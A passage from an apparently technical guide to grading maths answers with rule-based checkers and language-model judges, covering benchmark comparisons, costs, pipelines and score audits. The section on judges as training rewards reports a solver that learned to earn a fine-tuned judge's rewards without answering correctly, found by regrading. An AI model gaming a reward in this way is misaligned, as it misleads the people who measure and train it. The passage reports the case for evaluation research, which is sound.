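The 0.5B judge catches wrong answers as well as GPT-4o does. It does worse overall only because it fails to recognise some right answers, which suggests that the larger models are mainly better at telling when two answers are equivalent.

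Some of xVerify's advantage may come from having learned the annotators' rules. For example, the annotators rejected a matching answer if the response was irrelevant to the question. Neither GPT-4o's prompt nor xVerify's mentions this rule, but xVerify could have learned it from the human labels in its training set. That would make it more useful to the team that set the rules, but not necessarily better at mathematics.

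### Judges built to give scores

Chen and colleagues also tested judge models designed to rate the quality of a response. JudgeLM scores responses from 1 to 10, and Prometheus 2 scores them from 1 to 5 using a rubric. On the maths items in the generalisation set, three sizes of JudgeLM were right 15% to 45% of the time, and two sizes of Prometheus 2 were right 60% and 71% of the time.

These figures are even worse than they look. The published totals imply that only about a fifth of those answers were right, so a judge that always returned FALSE would have scored roughly 79%. The smallest JudgeLM scored 15.4%, which is worse than a judge that always returned TRUE. The conversion of scores into verdicts probably contributed to this result, along with poor grading.

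The prompts also fit the task badly. Prometheus received a rubric about whether the response showed logical and effective reasoning, so a well-argued solution with a wrong final answer could earn a high score. The comparison is good evidence that grading against a reference needs its own training, or at least its own prompt, but it is little guide to how well these models do the job they were built for.

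### VerifierBench

GPT-4o looks much weaker on VerifierBench, the test set that Liu and colleagues released with CompassVerifier. The test set has 2,817 items, including 900 in maths. Annotators marked 199 of the 2,817 as invalid, and the results below count these as wrong answers. The last column is calculated as before.

| Judge | Accuracy in maths | F1 in maths | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
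| GPT-4o | 63.9% | 34.9 | About 87 |
| xVerify-8B | 64.3% | 42.6 | About 119 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 69.4% | 54.7 | About 166 |
| CompassVerifier-3B | 76.3% | 71.0 | About 261 |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 84.1% | 80.8 | About 301 |

At least 301 of the 900 answers must be right, so GPT-4o accepted fewer than three in ten of the right ones. A judge that always returned FALSE would have scored between 54% and 67%, and might have been at least as accurate as GPT-4o. Liu and colleagues suspected from their annotation work that language models accept answers too readily, but at least 214 of GPT-4o's 325 errors in maths were false rejections.

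Formulas were the main difficulty. Across all subjects, GPT-4o had an F1 of 11.0 on formula answers, which corresponds to accepting about seven correct answers. CompassVerifier-32B accepted about 86.

### Why the scores are so low

VerifierBench consists of items that were left over after a series of graders had failed to agree. This lowers everyone's score, and for some models it does so by arithmetic. When three judges split on a verdict, either one or two of them are wrong, so their average accuracy on split items has to be between 33% and 67%. The three Qwen2.5 models that did the first round of filtering scored 53.0%, 51.6% and 53.1% in maths. (Items on which only the rule-based checker dissented can fall outside the limit.)

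GPT-4o wasn't one of the models that voted, but many of the same items are probably hard for it too, so its score of 63.9% is a poor guide to its accuracy in ordinary grading. If 95% of the responses to a benchmark are easy, a judge that grades 99% of those and 64% of the rest correctly is still 97% accurate overall. A benchmark like VerifierBench is useful for comparing how well judges grade awkward answers, but it can't be used to estimate the error in a solver's score.

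The selection may also favour CompassVerifier. Its makers kept the test items out of the training set, but both came from the same collection of responses, by the same solvers to the same questions. Training on artificial examples of known errors also exposed CompassVerifier to the kinds of difficulty in the test and to the test annotators' standards, such as rejecting a number with extra decimal places that rounds differently from the reference. GPT-4o received guidance only from its prompt.

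CompassVerifier's main teacher was DeepSeek-V3, so its win over GPT-4o doesn't show that it outdid its teacher. It also beat DeepSeek-V3 on this test, by 10 points in maths for the 7B version. But the filter had moved items on which DeepSeek-V3's verdicts were consistent into the training pool, so the test contained a high share of items on which DeepSeek-V3's verdicts were inconsistent.

### What the artificial examples added

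Liu and colleagues trained four versions of the 7B judge to measure the effect of the added examples. The figures are averages over maths, science, knowledge and general reasoning.

| Training data | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered responses only | 84.0% | 79.8 |
| With equivalent formulas | 86.7% | 82.8 |
| With examples of known errors | 86.4% | 82.0 |
| With both | 87.5% | 83.4 |

Both kinds of example helped. Their separate gains in F1 add up to 5.2 points, but using them together raised F1 by only 3.6, so the model must have learned some of the same things from both.

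GPT-4o's average F1 on the same test was 59.1. The judge was already more than 20 points ahead before training on artificial examples, which account for only about 15% of its final lead. Most of the lead came either from training on filtered responses with labels from several prompts, or from the resemblance between those responses and the test. The experiment can't separate these two explanations, so tests by other teams are more useful for that.

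### The first VerifyBench

Two teams have independently released test sets called VerifyBench. Zhao and colleagues tested Omni-Judge on the first, by Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) at Zhejiang University and the company Meituan. It contains 1,000 questions, spread evenly over the four types of answer, each with one right and one wrong response.

They also made VerifyBench-Hard, with 1,000 responses on which five general-purpose models had split three to two. Of these, 709 are wrong, so a judge that always returned FALSE would score 70.9%. The last column below covers the 340 hard items whose answers are numbers or expressions, which are the closest to maths grading.

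| Judge | VerifyBench | VerifyBench-Hard | Hard numbers and expressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.15% | 72.60% | 70.0% |
| xVerify-8B | 91.95% | 83.10% | 70.9% |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 92.55% | 87.90% | 81.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.85% | 87.90% | 83.2% |
| Math-Verify (rules) | 66.95% | 76.00% | 84.1% |

GPT-4o scores higher than both small judges on the balanced set but lower than both on the hard set. DeepSeek-V3, with 94.75% on the balanced set and 79.70% on the hard set, shows the same pattern against CompassVerifier-32B. A judge can therefore outperform its teacher on difficult items and still do worse on ordinary ones.

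The hard set somewhat favours trained judges. Yan and colleagues found that larger models were more likely to accept wrong answers, and a set in which 71% of the answers are wrong gives strict judges an advantage. The set also consists of items on which general-purpose models disagreed, so it over-represents their typical mistakes.

xVerify has almost no advantage over GPT-4o in maths. It graded 105 more hard items correctly, but 78 of those were multiple-choice questions and only three had numbers or expressions as answers. CompassVerifier had a substantial lead of 38 items on numbers and expressions. The rule-based checker did better than either, probably because it rarely accepts a wrong answer.

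GPT-4o's score on VerifyBench-Hard varies between measurements. Zhao and colleagues had measured it at 84.30%, nearly 12 points higher than in the table and slightly above xVerify-8B. A different prompt or a different dated version of GPT-4o could explain the difference, which is larger than the gap between GPT-4o and xVerify in Yan and colleagues' own results.

The balanced set also gives a rough measure of how much training helps. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 73.05% without training as a judge. Omni-Judge, built on the same model, scored 80.20% in Zhao and colleagues' test, and xVerify-8B, also built on it, scored 91.95%. Better training data can therefore add a lot to the same base model, but Qwen3-4B, a newer model half the size, scored 92.00% without training as a judge.

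### The second VerifyBench

The other test set, *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), is larger and more specialised. It contains 3,989 questions at university or competition level in maths, physics, chemistry and biology. A single model, QwQ-32B, answered them all, in responses averaging 4,553 tokens, and people labelled the results. The test did not include GPT-4o, so it cannot show whether small judges beat it, but it does compare trained judges with general-purpose ones.

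In maths, xVerify-8B was 81.6% accurate and the untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 78.2%, which makes them look similar. Their errors were nearly opposite. The percentages in the paper fit a set of 999 maths items with 362 right answers:

| Judge | Accuracy | Recall | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xVerify-8B | 81.6% | 55.8% | 160 of 362 | 24 of 637 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 78.2% | 92.0% | 29 of 362 | 189 of 637 |

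xVerify-8B rejected 44% of the right answers. The other xVerify judges were similar, with recalls between 54% and 65%. On its own generalisation set, the 8B judge had accepted more than four-fifths of the right answers in maths, so its ability to recognise equivalent forms did not carry over well to these harder questions.

Long responses are probably not the main cause. When Li and colleagues gave the 9B version only the solver's boxed answer, its accuracy across all four subjects was 89.1%, compared with 91.0% when it saw the full response. If the model had often failed to find the final answer in long working, seeing only the boxed answer should have raised its accuracy.

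*Reasoning over mathematical objects* reports the same weakness in other trained judges. Two fine-tuned judges, CompassVerifier and general-verifier, had agreement rates below 90%, mainly because of low recall, while Qwen3-4B reached 92.26% without being trained as a judge. A judge trained on one team's examples of equivalent answers may mark unfamiliar equivalent forms as wrong. This would lower the benchmark scores of solvers that give the most unusual correct answers.

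### Changing the prompt

Chen and colleagues used one prompt template for both training and testing xVerify. Liu and colleagues later ran it on VerifyBench-Hard with two prompts. xVerify-8B scored 83.2% with its own prompt, but it failed to follow the instructions at all with VerifyBench's prompt, so they could not score it.

CompassVerifier was trained on many reworded prompts, and its 32B version fell only from 89.7% to 86.8% when the prompt changed. The 7B version lost more in Zheng and colleagues' test with a different prompt. Changing the prompt can also lower the scores of models that weren't trained as judges. Qwen2.5-72B lost about 15 points in Liu and colleagues' comparison.

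This affects how to read the other results, because Li and colleagues gave every judge xVerify's prompt, and only xVerify had trained on it. In the runs limited to eight tokens of output, two other trained judges produced no valid verdicts because they write out their reasoning first. The limit also affected general-purpose models. Raising it to about 4,000 tokens left Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy in maths almost unchanged, at 77.9%, but cut its recall from 92% to 48%.

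A trained judge should therefore run with the exact prompt its makers supply, but this means a team can't rely on editing the prompt to change the grading standard. To accept answers without units, for example, the team may have to retrain the judge or handle those answers separately.

### Newer judges and a higher bar

By 2026, GPT-4o was no longer a demanding baseline. *AutoVerifier* lists results for newer judges on the first VerifyBench, including GPT-5.4-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI. SCI-Verifier was trained with reinforcement learning to reason briefly, and CoSineVerifier can use external tools to run calculations and convert units.

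| Judge | VerifyBench | VerifyBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| CompassVerifier-32B | 92.55% | 87.90% |
| SCI-Verifier-8B | Not given | 90.30% |
| CoSineVerifier-Tool-4B | 96.60% | 91.90% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 96.30% | 90.29% |

A judge with 4 billion parameters thus matches a commercial model much newer than GPT-4o, though on the balanced set it leads by only six answers out of 2,000. Calculation tools may explain its strength, since they can check numerical equivalence directly, but the table does not isolate their effect.

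Differences this small are hard to interpret because some of the remaining errors are in the tests themselves. *AutoVerifier* reports that, of 80 examined cases in which its system still disagreed with the labels, 53 involved annotation problems or ambiguity and only 27 were errors by the system. One ambiguous example is whether to accept $1 + 3.14$ when the reference answer is $1 + \pi$. It is wrong in an exact calculation but may be fine in an applied problem that expects a rounded value.

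## Choosing a grader and auditing its score

A team grading maths answers in late 2026 can run a rule-based checker, download a small judge, pay for a current commercial model, or run rules first and send the answers they reject to a model. The last option is the best starting point for most evaluations, because the rules settle the easy cases for free and the model can accept many of the right answers they wrongly reject. With any of these graders, the score can still be several points off, but grading a couple of hundred answers by hand is enough to estimate the error roughly.

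| Grader | Running cost | Main risk | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | Almost nothing | Rejects right answers in unfamiliar forms | Numbers and other short answers in a fixed format |
| Small judge | Graphics processor time | Errors on material unlike its training data | Long-running leaderboards, private data, training |
| Commercial model | A fee for every verdict | The provider may retire it | Difficult or free-text answers |
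| Rules first, then a model | Fees or processor time for rejected answers only | Passes any wrong answer that either grader accepts | Mixed formats and large volumes |

### What a verdict costs

Chen and colleagues paid $13.09 for GPT-4o to grade the 6,122 items in xVerify's test set, or 0.21 cents per verdict. When GPT-4o reasoned before giving each verdict, it cost $20.15, or 0.33 cents per verdict. At those rates, grading one solver's answers to all 4,428 Omni-MATH problems would cost $9.47 without reasoning or $14.57 with it.

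For a model that charges by the token, the cost of grading $N$ answers is

$$C = N \times \frac{T_{in}P_{in} + T_{out}P_{out}}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

where $T_{in}$ and $T_{out}$ are the average numbers of tokens the judge reads and writes, and $P_{in}$ and $P_{out}$ are the prices per million tokens. Suppose a small commercial model charges $0.50 for input and $4 for output (invented prices), and each grading prompt has 1,500 tokens. A 10-token verdict then costs 0.08 cents, and a full run of Omni-MATH costs $3.50. If the model writes 400 tokens of reasoning first, the run costs about $10.40, and most of that pays for the reasoning.

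These sums are too small to determine which grader a team should use if it evaluates only a few solvers. An 8-billion-parameter judge has no fee per verdict, but it needs a suitable graphics processor and someone to set it up, which can easily cost more than $10. Better reasons to choose one are that its weights stay the same for years and the answers never leave the team's own computers.

A solver produces far more answers during training. In the experiments by Huang and colleagues, each batch contained 1,024 problems with eight responses to each. At 0.21 cents per verdict, GPT-4o would cost about $17.50 per batch, or almost $9,000 for 500 batches, which makes rules and small judges much more attractive.

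Reasoning also increases the computation a small judge needs. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) compared Qwen3 models of up to 4 billion parameters with and without reasoning. Reasoning raised accuracy by about 10 points for less than twice the computation, while adding worked examples to the prompt took more than eight times the computation and helped only modestly. The tests used RewardBench, which asks for the better of two responses, so the gain may not apply to comparing final answers. In the maths tests by Laddha and colleagues, most small judges did better with quick verdicts.

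### How much the choice of rules matters

Rule-based graders can give very different scores. *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (2026), a blog post, applied three such graders to the same responses from two Qwen3 models, with eight responses to each of the 500 problems in MATH-500.

| Scorer | Where it looks for the answer | How it compares answers | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
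| A | A line starting with "Answer:" | As text | 18.55% | 35.05% |
| B | The same line, then a box | As text | 78.15% | 71.73% |
| C (Math-Verify) | A box or a plain number | With computer algebra | 96.35% | 94.53% |

The prompt specified an "Answer:" line, but the models had learned to box their answers and often left the line out. Checking the box for the answer raised the 8B model's score by 59.6 points. Computer algebra added another 18.2 points because it could match equivalent forms such as $\sqrt{8}$ and $2\sqrt{2}$. The 14B model scores higher than the 8B model under scorer A, but lower under scorers B and C.

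The post also scored the 8B model after it was trained to write shorter solutions. Its score rose 66 points to 84.97% under scorer A but fell more than three points to 93.00% under scorer C. The shorter solutions often had an "Answer:" line but no box, and scorer C could parse such a line only if it contained a number or simple arithmetic. A second pass over these lines recovered 129 of the 4,000 responses, raising the trained model's score to 96.2%. The same pass added at most 0.73 points to the score from before training, so the real loss was less than one point.

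The post recommends publishing the prompt, the extraction method, the comparison method and the library version, and using one scorer for every model in a comparison. This is sound advice, but using the same scorer doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. In the example, scorer C was the same before and after training but still produced a false loss because the solver's format had changed.

Rule-based graders can still make mistakes after their rules are improved. In *Rethinking Math Reasoning Evaluation*, Yosef, Anschel and colleagues (2026) present cases where symbolic comparison fails in two popular frameworks, Lighteval and SimpleRL. They propose a language model as the grader and report clear improvements. These failures are a good reason to add a model, but the rules can be kept and the model used only where they fail.

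### Rules first, then a model

In a rules-first pipeline, an answer passes if the rules accept it, and otherwise the model decides. If the rules accept a share $r_{rules}$ of the right answers, and the model accepts a share $m$ of the right answers that the rules rejected, the pipeline accepts

$$r = r_{rules} + (1 - r_{rules})\,m$$

Huang and colleagues measured this on answers from a strong open solver. On the hardest of their four maths datasets, the rule-based checker Math-Verify had a precision of 98.8% and a recall of 87.7%. The table shows results for four models on the same data, first used alone and then run after Math-Verify.

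| Model | Precision alone | Recall alone | Precision after rules | Recall after rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 94.8% | 72.1% | 95.4% | 90.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 97.9% | 88.0% | 97.1% | 90.4% |
| xVerify-3B | 98.9% | 92.5% | 98.9% | 95.8% |
| general-verifier (1.5B) | 98.0% | 95.8% | 98.0% | 97.6% |

Running the rules first raised every model's recall. The largest gain was 18 points, for the first model in the table, which had not been trained as a judge. Huang and colleagues observed that small models can overthink straightforward cases, and the rules settle most of those before they reach the model. In the pipeline, the two trained judges still did better than the untrained models.

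GPT-4o supplied the labels for this test. It agreed well with two human annotators on 1,000 examples (Cohen's kappa of 0.93). But xVerify was trained on GPT-4o's verdicts and may share some of its mistakes, which would make xVerify look slightly better than it is.

The model does not check answers that the rules have passed, so the pipeline cannot reject a wrong answer once the rules accept it. In the 2024 comparison with GPT-4o, the rules treated two unreadable answers as equal in 30 cases. A rule-based checker at the front of a pipeline should therefore be strict and pass nothing it could not parse.

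Rules also reduce the number of paid verdicts. If a solver is right 85% of the time and the rules accept 78% of its right answers, they accept about 66% of all answers, leaving 34% for the model to grade. At GPT-4o's old rate, grading Omni-MATH would then cost about $3.20 instead of $9.47.

### What researchers used in 2026

In *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (October 2026), Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested a method for training AI agents and graded the maths answers mainly by symbolic matching. They used a commercial model, gpt-5.6-luna, only for problems whose reference answer is a description that no matcher can check. The model received the problem, the reference answer, the extracted answer and the first 8,000 characters of the response. Supplying the extracted answer separately is sensible, because truncating the response could remove it.

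This fallback is narrower than the pipeline that Huang and colleagues tested. If the reference answer is a formula and the matcher fails to recognise an equivalent one, no model reviews the rejection. For search questions, the same team used the broader design, in which the model reviews extracted answers that fail an exact match. Using it for maths would have required more model calls but probably recovered some right answers.

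In *Distribution Corrected Offline Data Distillation for Large Language Models* (May 2026), Zhang, Yang and colleagues trained small solvers on larger models' solutions and used GPT-5.4-mini for every verdict. The prompt tells the judge to compare only the final answers, not the reasoning, and to reply with one word, CORRECT or WRONG. Decimals pass only if they equal the exact value. The judge was not told which training method had produced an answer, so it could not favour a method by name.

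Some of the differences in that paper are small enough for grading errors to matter. On 200 Omni-MATH problems, the new method raised a solver's score from 26.5% to 29.5%, a gain of six answers. A judge that was wrong 2% of the time would misgrade about four answers from each version of the solver. Errors shared by both versions would cancel, but the gain of 23 answers out of 500 on MATH-500 is stronger evidence for the method.

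Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, trained solvers to state how confident they are, and tested how much their results depended on the choice of judge. Any team with stored responses can easily do the same test.

A small judge could also use selective prediction, in which a model answers only when its confidence is above a threshold and leaves the rest to people. Its confidence would be the probability it gives to its verdict. These probabilities need not be accurate, as long as right verdicts tend to get higher ones than wrong verdicts. But a threshold that meets an accuracy target on one set of data may miss it on new data. On medical questions, one of the methods that Luo and colleagues compared was 81.0% accurate above its threshold on the data used to set it and 72.2% accurate on new questions, against a target of 75%. It answered only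 about 18 of the new questions, so chance could account for much of the drop. A team needs a larger sample of confident verdicts to tell whether it can trust them.

A small encoder, a model that classifies text but does not write it, is a cheaper option for grading large numbers of answers. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) proposes one as a more robust alternative to text-matching rules.

### Judges as training rewards

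When a judge supplies the rewards for a solver's reinforcement learning, false rejections discard useful examples and slow learning. False acceptances can be worse, because the solver can learn to produce wrong answers that the judge accepts.

Huang and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5-7B solver with rewards either from rules alone or from rules followed by a model. The maths columns show its average accuracy on six benchmarks after training on two problem sets. The science column shows its accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions, after training on a broader mix of subjects. All figures come from the best point in each run.

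| Source of the reward | Maths (DeepScaleR) | Maths (Skywork-OR1) | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 41.0% | 41.0% | 36.4% |
| Rules alone | 55.0% | 58.7% | 41.4% |
| Rules, then an untrained 1.5B model | 57.3% | Not run | Not run |
| Rules, then general-verifier | 57.0% | 60.6% | 45.0% |
| Rules, then the authors' own fine-tuned 1.5B judge | 55.6% | 55.5% | 35.9% |

Backing up the rules with a model could add two to four points. The gain was largest in science, where the rules had marked only 47% of right answers as correct. The untrained model lengthened the maths run by about a quarter, a modest increase for a gain of 2.3 points.

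Huang and colleagues made the judge in the last row of the table by fine-tuning the untrained 1.5B model on examples that agreed with GPT-4o's verdicts. On answers that the rules had rejected, fine-tuning raised its precision from 68% to 73% and its recall from 49% to 62%. Surprisingly, the fine-tuned judge was a worse source of rewards than the untrained one. In the science run, the solver never did better than it had before training.

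The researchers found the reason by regrading. At each checkpoint, they had the solver answer 1,000 sampled training problems and compared the judge's rewards with GPT-4o's verdicts. After about 450 iterations on DeepScaleR, the judge's rewards rose sharply while GPT-4o's fell. The solver had learned to earn the judge's rewards without answering correctly. A static test can't reveal this, because its wrong answers come from solvers that weren't trained to earn those rewards.

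xVerify-3B held up much better. Its average reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training, and the solver reached 21.7% on the AIME 2024 contest, compared with 15.3% when trained with rules alone. xVerify outputs only a verdict, and Huang and colleagues think this makes it harder to mislead than a judge that writes out its reasoning. The evidence for that explanation is thinner than for the result itself, since the judges also differ in size and training data, and general-verifier, which does write reasoning, produced good results in the table.

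They advise using rules alone where both precision and recall are high, running a model after the rules elsewhere, and preferring models that give a direct verdict. A team should also keep an independent grader out of the training loop and regularly regrade a sample with it. The judge that supplied the rewards should not produce the final score, because its error rate on the solver's answers may have changed during training.

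### Auditing a score

An audit compares a sample of the grader's verdicts with human ones. The procedure below works for a rule-based checker, a judge or a pipeline.

1. For each solver, divide the answers by difficulty and by the grader's verdict, then draw a random sample from each group. Rejections need a larger share than their number suggests, because right answers hide among them. Outputs that the software could not parse form a group of their own.
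2. Have two people grade each sampled answer without seeing the solver's name, the grader's verdict or its justification. Agree beforehand on rules for units, rounding and missing conditions. If the reference answer looks wrong, record whether the answer matches it and, separately, whether the answer is mathematically correct.
3. Count false acceptances and false rejections separately, and weight each group by its size in the full set.
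4. Run a second judge, preferably from another company, on all the answers and read a sample of the disagreements.
5. If the audit leads to a change in the prompt or the rules, draw a new sample to test the change.

Consider an invented solver with 4,200 answers, of which the judge accepted 3,360, or 80%. To keep the example short, it ignores difficulty.

| Judge's verdict | Answers | Audited | Right according to people | Estimated right answers in full set |
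|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRUE | 3,360 | 140 | 138 | 3,312 |
| FALSE | 840 | 70 | 24 | 288 |
| Total | 4,200 | 210 | 162 | 3,600 |

The solver's estimated accuracy is 3,600 out of 4,200, or 85.7%, nearly six points above the judge's score. The raw share of right answers in the audit, 162 out of 210 or 77.1%, is too low because the audit deliberately oversampled rejections.

The 95% margin of error is about 2.7 points. A plain random sample, graded by people without the judge, would need about 630 answers to match it. Even an imperfect judge therefore saves a lot of work, because it sorts the answers into one group that is nearly all right and another that is mostly wrong. If each verdict takes three minutes, two people who each grade all 210 answers will need 21 hours in total, and their time will cost far more than the judge's fees.

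In the same table, the judge accepted 3,312 of the 3,600 right answers (92%) and 48 of the 600 wrong ones (8%). The 8% is very uncertain because it rests on two wrong answers among the 140 audited acceptances, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 24%. An audit of this size gives a good estimate of a strong solver's accuracy but a poor estimate of how often the judge accepts wrong answers.

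Near misses deserve particular attention when people look for false acceptances, because a judge that compares answers loosely would pass some of them. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) tested 18 models on questions that often depend on reading an image, and found that 40% of the failures it examined were off by one or had a single wrong element.

The second judge in step 4 helps people find errors, but it can't measure the error rate by itself, because both judges may be wrong about the same answer. Its agreement rate is also easy to misread, because judges sometimes agree by chance. *Humanity's First Exam* used a language model to label the main cause of 1,492 failures, then repeated the labelling with Gemini 4 Carbon. The two judges chose the same cause 84% of the time, with a kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of 0.81. Kappa was that high because there were many possible causes,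 which made chance agreement unlikely. On TRUE or FALSE verdicts split evenly, the same 84% would give a kappa of only 0.68.

### Correcting a score with known error rates

Sometimes a team knows a judge's error rates and wants to correct a score without a new audit. Let $t$ be the solver's true accuracy, $r$ the share of right answers that the judge accepts and $a$ the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The observed score $s$ is then

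$$s = rt + a(1-t), \qquad \text{so} \qquad t = \frac{s-a}{r-a}$$

Epidemiologists use the same correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

With $r = 0.92$ and $a = 0.08$, an observed 80% becomes

$$\frac{0.80-0.08}{0.92-0.08} = \frac{0.72}{0.84} = 85.7\%$$

which matches the audit. An observed 30% becomes 0.22/0.84, or 26.2%. The judge underrates the strong solver, which has many right answers to lose, and overrates the weak one, which has many wrong answers that might slip through. The two solvers are really 59.5 points apart, but the judge shows a gap of only 50. At 50% the two kinds of error cancel and the score needs no correction.

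The corrected score is less certain than the observed one, because $r$ and $a$ are estimates too. If they come from $n_r$ right and $n_a$ wrong answers in a separate audit, and the judge graded $n$ answers in all, the standard error is approximately

$$\frac{1}{r-a}\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n} + t^2\,\frac{r(1-r)}{n_r} + (1-t)^2\,\frac{a(1-a)}{n_a}}$$

For the strong solver, with 4,200 answers and error rates estimated from 100 right and 100 wrong answers, the 95% margin is 5.7 points. Treating the error rates as exact would understate it at 1.4 points. Most of the uncertainty comes from $r$ because most of this solver's answers are right. Further human verdicts should therefore go mainly to right answers for a strong solver and to wrong answers for a weak one.

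The margin is also valid only if the error rates apply to the solver in question, and often they don't. In the 2026 audit, for instance, Omni-Judge's error rates on GPT-5's answers were a poor guide to its error rates on the other solvers' answers. Suppose the judge marks 80% of each of two solvers' answers correct, with $r$ and $a$ at 0.92 and 0.08 for the first solver and 0.97 and 0.20 for the second. Their true accuracies are 85.7% and 77.9%, but correcting both scores with the first solver's rates would give both 85.7%.

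Error rates can differ between solvers for several reasons, the simplest of which is format. On GPQA, the text patterns tested in *BERT-as-a-Judge* failed to find an answer in 4.9% of responses from Apertus 8B, an open model, and in 21.2% of responses from its 70-billion-parameter version. The larger model would have lost more marks for reasons unrelated to its knowledge.

Training can also change how a solver presents its final answer. Zhang, Yang and colleagues examined 100 MATH problems that two versions of a solver had both answered correctly. After ordinary fine-tuning, 75% of the solutions stated several different final answers, compared with none after the new method. GPT-5.4-mini is instructed to use the answer marked as final, but also to fail a solution that states a wrong value as its final answer anywhere. These rules conflict when a solution marks the right answer as final but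 states a wrong one as final elsewhere, which affects almost only the version trained with ordinary fine-tuning.

A judge's accuracy also depends on who wrote the solution. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) had strong judges grade language models' and students' solutions to the same high-school exam problems. The judges failed on 12.8% of the models' solutions and 28.7% of the students'. They were grading the reasoning step by step, which is harder than comparing final answers, so the gap may be a different size when judges compare only final answers.

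A corrected score above 100% or below zero is a warning that the borrowed rates may not fit. With $r = 0.92$ and $a = 0.08$, an observed 95% would become 103.6%. But most bad corrections will look reasonable, as the 85.7% and 77.9% do. A team that can't audit a solver is safer calculating the correction with each set of error rates it has for similar solvers and publishing the whole range.
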